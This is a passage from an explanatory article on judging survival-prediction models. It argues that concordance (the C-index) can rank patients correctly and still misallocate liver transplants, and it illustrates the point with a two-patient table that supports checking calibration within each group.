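- The error of one website model grew with the length of the forecast, but so did the error of a simple forecast that gave every user the same risk. The model had not become worse by comparison.
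- Removing any single measurement from the hard-drive model barely affected its C-index, so its accuracy did not depend on one measurement alone.

The fifth hypothesis, about bias from early repayment, passed narrowly and would have failed under an equally reasonable reading of the researchers' rule. The study therefore supports checking calibration, but gives little evidence that the C-index often picks the wrong model. It also did not compare groups of people.

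### When the task is a queue

Despite both criticisms, concordance is still useful when a hospital has to rank patients. Lillelund and colleagues themselves recommend ranking measures for deciding who gets a scarce medical resource. Qi and colleagues, who favour the mean absolute error for predicting survival times, give the example of liver transplants, where the patient at the highest risk of death should come first. A model that predicted twice the true survival time for every patient would still rank them correctly.

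This defence works only if the hospital ranks patients by the same score that the auditor tests. The UK liver scheme ranks them by the difference between two predictions, which depends on the sizes of the predictions as well as their order.

| | With a transplant | Without | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient, true chances | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Second patient, true chances | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
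| First patient, predicted | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Second patient, predicted | 80% | 45% | 35 points |

The model correctly ranks the two patients' survival both with and without a transplant, but it offers the liver to the wrong one. If it underestimated survival without a transplant mainly in the first patient's group, the other group would receive fewer livers than it should, even though the concordance of both predictions was perfect. An auditor of such a scheme would need to check calibration in each group as well as ranking.
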